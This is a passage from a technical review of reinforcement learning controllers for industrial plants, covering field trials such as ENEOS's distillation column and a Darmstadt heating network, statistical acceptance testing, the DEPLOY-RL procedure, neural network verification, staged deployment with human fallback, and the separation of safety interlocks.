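where $k$ is large if the present state and action resemble a stored example $(s_i,a_i)$. Learning adjusts the weights $w_i$. "Factorial" refers to splitting up the set of actions. If each of two valves has five possible moves, there are 25 combinations, but only ten moves to score if the program treats the valves separately.

The policy is therefore neither a deep network nor a linear function of the measurements. In their survey, Lawrence and colleagues list a close relative, factorial fast-food dynamic policy programming, among methods with a linear approximator. "Linear" there means the score is linear in the weights, as in the random Fourier policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues. Such a policy is simpler in structure than a deep network, but it can represent complicated rules if it has many terms. In its accounts of the ENEOS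 project, Yokogawa doesn't state how many terms this policy has.

The companies trained the controller in a simulator based on plant data, and engineers then checked its behaviour. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the accepted ones by hand. It then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators would usually have made about 3,400 manual adjustments in that time. Control Global reports that nobody had to take over and that no product fell below specification.

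After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for about another year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and ENEOS then adopted it permanently. In a joint press release with ENEOS, Yokogawa (2023) states that the controller reduced steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, not all the steam the column uses. The release doesn't describe the period of manual control used for the comparison, and both companies have an interest in the result.

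The comparison with manual control also doesn't show how much learning contributed to the steam savings. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the program can operate the two valves at the same time, which one person can't do. A conventional controller that moved both valves together might also have saved some of the steam, although earlier attempts to automate them had failed.

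The evidence on robustness is encouraging but inconsistent. The press release lists as a benefit that the same control model could remain in use after the company modified the plant during the shutdown. According to the customer story, a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both accounts could be true if the old model still worked and engineers replaced it anyway, but then most of the year of operation tested a policy that they had revised with data from the real plant.

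At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, an ENEOS manager said that the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model, despite daily changes in the feed. Staff have continued to refine the model, so four years of use doesn't show how long an unchanged policy would have lasted. The controller worked within rule-based limits throughout, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

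### Gas treatment at Fadhili

Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco have since installed several FKDPP controllers at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas, using steam and amine, a chemical that absorbs the gases. The composition of the incoming gas and the outdoor temperature both vary. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports preliminary reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in electricity use. The article doesn't give the baseline for these figures or the period they cover.

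The article also states that such controllers can adapt to situations not explicitly included in training, and that they need no predefined model. The claim about models applies only to the algorithm, because the project began with a detailed simulator of the plant. The article reports no test of the claim about adaptation, such as performance with a feed outside the simulated range.

### Cooling and heating systems

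Researchers at Google and DeepMind tested a more complex controller, which used neural networks and learned from recorded operating data, in live trials on two commercial cooling systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other, compared with the existing rule-based control. A complex policy therefore doesn't necessarily lose its advantage over a simpler rule outside a simulator.

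Lademann and colleagues found the opposite in a heating network that supplies a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has a gas boiler, a heat store and two engines that produce heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the learned policy chose one of three settings for each of these four components, which gives 81 combinations. They trained the policy with PPO in a simulator that they had calibrated on real data. Over two days, the simulator's total for electricity was within 6 percent of the measured value, and its total for gas was within 5 percent. However, several fitted constants ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which suggests that the model was incomplete or the measurements were faulty.

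The table compares the policy with the factory's usual rules across 90 days in the simulator and three days on the real network. The reward per day is the published total divided by the number of days.

| Measure | Simulated: rules | Simulated: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature | 1.1 K | 0.9 K | 1.1 K | 3.5 K |
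| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average engine run | 15.6 h | 4.4 h | 11.2 h | 10.8 h |
| Carbon dioxide, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
| Reward per day | −20 | −15 | −32 | −99 |

The learned policy ran stably on the real network, but its costs were 4 percent higher than those of the rules, whereas in simulation they had been 18 percent lower. The temperature shortfall was the most serious failure, because the network exists to deliver heat at the right temperature. The daily penalty became more than six times as large for the learned policy and about one and a half times as large for the rules.

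Some of these changes have causes other than the gap between simulation and reality. The rules also scored differently on the real network, so the three test days were not typical of the simulation. The real tests of the two controllers also started from different storage temperatures, which matters a lot over only three days. The learned policy was almost equally efficient in both settings, and it lost its lead in efficiency because the rules did better on the real network.

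The policy also ran the plant oddly, keeping the heat store active all the time, switching often between charging and discharging, and never using the second engine. This steadied the temperature but made no use of changes in the electricity price. Lademann and colleagues blame the lack of price and demand forecasts, the reward weighting, and the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The discount factor has a large effect here because the controller acts every three minutes, or 480 times a day. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a saving made a day later counts for less than 1 percent of its value, and with 0.999 it counts for 62 percent.

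Engineers wrote the simple rules for the real network, so that network was the rules' nominal condition and only the learned policy had to cope with a change. The comparison therefore doesn't show that simple rules transfer to a real plant better than neural networks do. A fair test of simplicity would train a small policy in the same simulator and move it to the same real network.

### Simplicity was never the only difference

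None of these trials isolates the effect of a policy's simplicity. Whenever they compared a simpler controller with a more complex one, the two also differed in other ways that could explain the result.

| Trial | Learned controller | Compared with | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | PID with four learned weights | PID with settings from other methods | the goal of the tuning |
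| Simulated reactor | small network that sets a PID controller | larger network without PID, static PID | memory of past errors, ability to change settings |
| ENEOS column | FKDPP | operators | automation, control of both valves at once |
| Fadhili gas plant | FKDPP | not stated | unknown |
| Two cooling systems | neural networks | rules | use of recorded data, freedom to choose settings |
| Heating network | neural network | rules | training in a simulator, starting temperatures |

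Lawrence and colleagues found few applications of reinforcement learning to physical process plants, and most of those were PID tuning or other small problems, often on tanks. A company that abandons a learned controller after a disappointing trial has little reason to publish the result, so the successes at ENEOS and Fadhili may make such controllers look more successful than they usually are.

A laboratory could use the two tanks to run the kind of experiment suggested for simulated robots, comparing frozen policies of different sizes. Researchers would include a PID controller, give every policy the same access to past errors, and then partly close the drain, add a delay and make the pump stick. Each change of target takes four minutes, so the tests would take days at most. On a production column, the operator would have to accept off-specification product whenever a policy failed.

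## Deciding whether a learned controller may run a plant

An operator with a trained policy needs to know whether that policy can run their plant, not whether simple policies are more robust in general. Tests can show this within limits, provided the operator decides what counts as passing before seeing any results.

### What to settle before testing

Before testing a policy, the operator has to specify the range of operating conditions, what counts as a failure, what failure rate is tolerable, and which fallback controller takes over if the policy isn't good enough. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) calls such a specification a deployment contract. An engineer who writes it after watching a policy fail under a long delay might be tempted to decide that such delays are too rare to count.

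The contract also has to state how often each condition occurs. Suppose 30 percent of the test runs are under stress, and the policy fails in 15 percent of those and no others. Its overall failure rate is 4.5 percent. On a plant where 60 percent of runs are under stress, the same policy fails in 9 percent of all runs.

The definition of failure has to suit the limit. Bloor and colleagues note in their survey that constrained reinforcement learning typically satisfies its constraints only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems. A failure rate also depends on run length. If a plant operates around the clock in eight-hour runs and 5 percent of them fail, it has about one failure a week.

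The fallback controller must be able to recover the plant from any state the policy leaves it in. In the one-dimensional plant from the earlier examples, suppose the actuator can't push harder than 1 in either direction. Uncorrected deviations grow by 20 percent per step, so once the deviation reaches 5, no controller can bring the plant back. If the policy is pushing the wrong way at full strength and the handover takes one step, the handover has to begin before the deviation reaches 3.3. If it takes three steps, it has to begin before the deviation reaches 0.79.

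### Fifty-nine runs without a failure

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.05$ and $n = 59$, this is 4.8 percent. A policy that fails at least 5 percent of the time would therefore seldom complete 59 runs without failing, so an engineer who sees 59 successes in a row can claim a failure rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

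This test also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in only 1 percent of runs has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 59 runs. A longer test that allows a few failures reduces this problem.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to support a rate below 5% | Chance that a policy with a 1% rate passes | Runs needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
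| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |

The calculation assumes that the engineer tests one policy, once. If 20 candidates each fail in 5 percent of runs, the chance that at least one passes the 59-run test is 63 percent. The Occam bound allows for the same kind of luck when training chooses among many policies.

The result also applies only to the conditions sampled. Venkataraman and Seiler's four-parameter controller would probably pass 59 runs on its nominal plant, even though an actuator 2 percent stronger makes it unstable. A condition that occurs in 2 percent of runs has a 30 percent chance of not occurring in any of the 59. On a real plant, 59 eight-hour runs take 20 days and are hardly independent, because they share a season and perhaps a batch of feed.

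### How DEPLOY-RL reaches a verdict

*DEPLOY-RL* is a procedure for judging a policy after training, with a simulator of the plant. Each run gets a score:

$$f = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\text{CVaR}_{0.05} + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the rate at which the run violates the plant's limits, CVaR (conditional value at risk) measures how bad the worst 5 percent of outcomes are, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure, and a policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5 percent of runs under the contract.

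Because the score is a weighted sum, good results in one term can offset bad results in another. With $v = 0.1$, a tail term of 0.3 and a recovery term of 0.2, the score is 0.82, which passes. If $v$ is the share of time outside the limits, a controller could leave the plant outside them for 48 minutes of an eight-hour run and still pass. That may be acceptable for paper moisture, but a single violation of a reactor's pressure limits should count as a failure.

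Most settings are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and further runs there add little. The program therefore fits a statistical model to the scores so far, which gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for every combination $x$ of noise, delay and drift. It runs the next simulation where

$$a(x) = -|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

is largest. The first term favours settings near the boundary between passing and failing, and the second favours settings the model knows little about. The weight $w(x)$ is high for conditions that are common under the contract. With the published settings, the last term can grow to almost 10 while the other two stay below about 2, so late in the search common conditions may crowd out those near the boundary. Even so, the weighting helped in the experiments. Without it, the share of deployed policies that were unsafe rose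 from 4.4 to 8.2 percent.

The program then summarises the search in a few statistics, from which a small neural network predicts the policy's risk $\hat p$. The network trained on 200 other policies, and its predictions may be too optimistic. To correct for this, Jang and colleagues apply it to 500 further policies whose true status they establish with fresh simulations:

1. For each calibration policy, set $y = 1$ if it is unsafe and $y = 0$ if it is safe, and calculate the error $\max(0,\, y - \hat p)$.
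2. Sort the 500 errors and take the 451st smallest as a safety margin $q$.
3. For the new policy, deploy if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$, reject if $\hat p > 0.05$, and otherwise abstain, which leaves the plant with the fallback controller.

Suppose 100 of the 500 are unsafe. The 400 safe ones have an error of zero, so $q$ is the 51st smallest error among the unsafe ones. If $q$ is 0.03, the procedure deploys a policy with a predicted risk of 0.01, abstains at 0.04 and rejects at 0.30.

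### Results on two simulated plants

Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on a proprietary simulation of a paper mill, with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs. The table shows averages over both simulations.

| Procedure | Unsafe share of deployed policies | Policies given a definite decision | Unsafe share when 85% get a decision | Runs per policy |
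|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DEPLOY-RL* | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Ordinary boundary search | not reported | not reported | 7.2% | 185 |

In the main comparison, *DEPLOY-RL* roughly halved the share of deployed policies that were unsafe relative to the ensemble, the best competitor. Its advantage over an ordinary boundary search was smaller, with 4.8 percent unsafe against 7.2 percent for the search, but it also needed 18 percent fewer runs. The option to abstain mattered most, since 16.4 percent of deployed policies were unsafe without it.

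Conventional controllers did worse by the same measure, with 22.3 percent for PID and 11.2 percent for robust MPC, the type used as the fallback. Abstaining is therefore safe only if the fallback has passed its own test.

### What the ten percent guarantee covers

The procedure comes with a theorem:

$$\Pr[\text{deploy and unsafe}] \le 0.10.$$

The theorem limits the probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe to 10 percent, whereas the reported 4.4 percent is the share of unsafe policies among those deployed. If the procedure deploys half of all policies, up to 20 percent of the deployed ones could be unsafe under the theorem. If it deploys one in ten, all of them could be. The experimental result is much better than the theorem guarantees, but it was measured on two simulators and may not hold on a third.

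If fewer than 50 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, $q$ is zero and the procedure never abstains. The bound then holds trivially, because deploying every policy without any test would also be wrong less than about 10 percent of the time. If $q$ exceeds 0.05, the procedure can't deploy anything.

The theorem also assumes that the new policy resembles the calibration policies as closely as they resemble one another. Jang and colleagues trained their calibration policies with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. The assumption fails for a policy that an engineer has picked as the best of many, or for a PID controller assessed against 500 neural networks. Network size was one of the settings, but the paper doesn't break down the verdicts by size, which would have been useful evidence on simplicity.

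The contract must also match actual conditions. When conditions differed from it by 10 percent, the unsafe share rose to 7.2 percent. With a 30 percent difference, it rose to 19.4 percent, or 9.2 percent with repeated recalibration. Jang and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee as relative to the simulator, and recommend that operators check the simulator and run the policy in shadow mode, where it calculates actions without carrying them out.

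A simple acceptance test compares well with all this. An engineer could draw the same number of runs, 152, at random from the contract and deploy the policy if no more than two fail. An unsafe policy would pass less than 5 percent of the time, whatever other policies look like, and one with a true failure rate of 1 percent would pass 80 percent of the time. The 14 methods in the published comparison don't appear to include this test. The boundary search does have one clear advantage, since it shows where a policy starts to fail, which an engineer can use to set the policy's operating limits.

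### What a simple policy makes easier

A simple policy can be easier to approve even if it generalises no better than a complex one. If the policy and the model of the plant are both linear, an engineer can calculate the gain, phase and delay margins without running any tests. This calculation would have shown that Venkataraman and Seiler's controller was fragile. Bloor and colleagues call stability guarantees critical in process engineering and note that standard reinforcement learning doesn't provide them.

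An engineer can also read a short formula and look for trouble. In the two-tank system of Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa, the learned command for the valve that diverts water to the lower tank is

$$u_2 = 4.243\cos 2x_2 - 4.240\cos 2x_1,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the levels in the upper and lower tanks. The valve opens only when the upper tank is fuller, which makes sense. Now suppose the lower tank's sensor sticks at zero while the target is 0.5. Putting $x_2 = 0$ into the two formulas shows that the pump runs at full power and the lower tank overflows. The engineer has found a dangerous fault on paper, along with its remedy, a high-level alarm with its own sensor. A neural network might behave in the same way, but reading its weights would not reveal it.

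A formula's sensitivity is also easier to bound than a deep network's. From the coefficients of their three formulas, Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa calculated upper limits of 18.4, 16.0 and 0.32 on how strongly the action can react to a change in the state. The largest values they found on a dense grid were 12.0, 9.4 and 0.19, so the limits were at most 1.7 times the true maximums. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' norms can give a far looser limit, and a tighter one requires an optimisation that takes more computation.

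Simple policies may also need fewer tests. When a deviation doubles, a linear policy doubles its correction, up to the actuator's limits, so a test at one size of deviation helps predict the response at others. A network can behave differently in a small region that no test covers. The number of tests needed depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of weights. Testing every combination of ten values per input takes 1,000 tests for a policy with three inputs and $10^{18}$ for one that reads all 18 sensors of the paper mill.

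Testing is still necessary. Training penalised the obstacle formula for collisions but did not rule them out. The formula failed once in 500 runs, from which we can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 1 percent, and that may not be low enough.

### Proofs about neural networks

Programs that verify neural networks weaken the case for simple policies, because they can sometimes prove that a network is safe. They follow a whole set of starting states through the loop instead of simulating one run at a time. Suppose the one-dimensional plant with a gain of 0.7 can start at any deviation between −1 and 1. A crude program bounds the plant and the policy separately. Since $1.2x$ can be as large as 1.2 and the action as large as 0.7, it calculates that the next deviation could be as large as 1.9. The action always opposes the deviation, so the next deviation is actually at most 0.5.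 After ten steps, the crude bound is 613 and the true maximum is 0.001.

Better programs keep track of how the action depends on the state, or split the starting set into small pieces and bound each one, but both methods take more computation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines the two and reports significant improvements, but still calls scalability the central obstacle. Existing programs for closed loops can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of practical autonomous systems. Those that encode the whole loop as one optimisation problem fail on large networks, and those that pass bounds from step to step lose too much precision.

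Verifying a network on its own is easier than verifying it together with the plant. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest whose benchmarks include image-recognition networks far larger than most control policies. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. They also warn that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, so results very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network. Even a proof that the network's output stays within limits doesn't show that the plant will stay within its own limits.

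Recent proofs of closed-loop stability cover small systems, whereas a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for a plant with three state variables, within a limited region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves systems with more variables to future work. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), simple interval bounds often become useless over large regions, and exact logical solvers scale poorly. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) reports that exact methods are hard to extend to large state spaces and deeper networks, and uses faster, approximate bounds instead.

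Where a proof is possible, it covers every condition in the stated set, which no number of test runs can do. But it applies only to a model of the plant. Small networks with few inputs are the easiest to verify, so for now this is another reason to prefer simple controllers.

### From advice to full control

Testing should catch a learned controller's basic mistakes before it reaches the real plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to realistic non-production systems with real hardware before any trial in production. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other government agencies.

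On the plant, the policy can start by only advising the operator, as it did for six months at ENEOS. This exposes gross errors but is weak evidence of stability, because the operator's actions determine what happens next. In the one-dimensional plant, a policy with a gain of 2.5 recommends a correction in the right direction at every step. While an operator with a gain of 0.7 keeps the plant steady, the log shows only that the policy recommends larger corrections than the operator makes. If the policy took control, each deviation would be 30 percent larger than the last.

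At the next stage, the policy acts within narrow limits on top of a trusted controller. Suppose the trusted controller keeps a gain of 0.7 and the policy may add up to 0.1 to the action in either direction. Without other disturbances, the policy's contribution can never push the deviation beyond 0.2 at nominal actuator strength, or beyond 0.33 at any strength between 0.5 and 1.5. These limits hold however complex the policy is and however badly it acts, because the simplicity of the inner controller provides the guarantee.

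Lademann and colleagues divided control of their heating network in a similar way. The learned policy made only the supervisory decisions, such as when to run each engine, while the existing controls continued to operate the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the range from 45 to 85 °C during production, the usual rules took over until it returned. This protects against dangerous temperatures but not against mediocre control, such as the policy falling short of its target temperature.

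If a learned controller has full control of a plant, people may notice problems too late. CISA advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to a system without AI. It also recommends interpretable models where possible, which favours simple policies. People who rarely run a plant by hand can lose the skill, so a manual fallback becomes less reliable the longer the policy works well.

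### Watching for drift

An acceptance test describes the plant as it was during the test. Afterwards, the operator has to check whether conditions are still within the contract. One way is to compare each measurement with the prediction of a fixed model. In the one-dimensional plant, the difference is

$$x_{t+1} - (1.2\,x_t + u_t) = (b-1)\,u_t + w_t,$$

where $b$ is the actuator's strength and $w_t$ is random noise. If the actuator has lost 20 percent of its strength, an action of 0.3 produces a difference of 0.06 in size. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it takes about 25 such actions before the average difference is three times its standard error.

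But if the policy keeps the plant very close to its target, $u_t$ is nearly zero and the differences give almost no information about $b$. The wear then shows up only after a large disturbance, when the operator most needs the actuator. Planned changes of target can serve as regular checks for wear.

A good controller can also hide drift by compensating for it. When a PID controller compensates for a partly blocked tank outlet, an operator who watches only the level will see nothing wrong, even though the pump command shows a steady trend. CISA recommends logging both the inputs and outputs of AI components. When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator should treat the earlier acceptance test as out of date and repeat it after any retraining.

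### Interlocks outside the controller

A safety interlock shuts down the plant, or puts it into another safe state, when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for such systems in the process industry. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the standard. *Functional safety* (IEC, 2017) is a later edition, so a designer should check the figures below against the current text.

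The 2003 edition limits how much a designer may rely on ordinary control. If a control system failure would require the interlock to act, the designer must assume at least $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. If the control system also counts as a layer of protection, the designer may claim only that it reduces the risk by a factor of less than 10. These limits apply to any control system not built to the standard, however simple or well tested its policy is.

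Acceptance tests for learned policies deal with much higher failure rates. A policy that fails in 5 percent of eight-hour runs fails about 600 times as often as one with a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour. Not every such failure is dangerous, but if each one required an interlock that fails once in 100 demands, an accident would happen about every 22 months. With the same interlock and $10^{-5}$ dangerous control failures per hour, or one in 11 years, an accident would happen about every 1,100 years. Supporting a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour by testing alone would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. The controller therefore needs a low failure rate even with an interlock, and passing a modest acceptance test isn't enough to justify leaving the interlock out.

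Separation includes the sensors, because in the two-tank example an interlock that reads the same stuck sensor as the policy would let the tank overflow. The 2003 edition prohibits sharing a device if its failure would both disrupt control and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. It also requires the plant to stay in the safe state until someone resets it, unless the safety specification says otherwise. A fallback controller like the one on the heating network can return control to the policy automatically, which is one reason not to treat it as an interlock.

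The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, gives another reason to separate control systems from safety systems. Engineers change control systems far more often, and separation lets them do so without affecting the safety system. Without it, they would have to reassess the plant's protection each time they retrained a policy because the catalyst had aged or the tariff had changed. The guidance describes designs that range from fully separate equipment to control and safety programs running on the same processor, where independence is harder to demonstrate.
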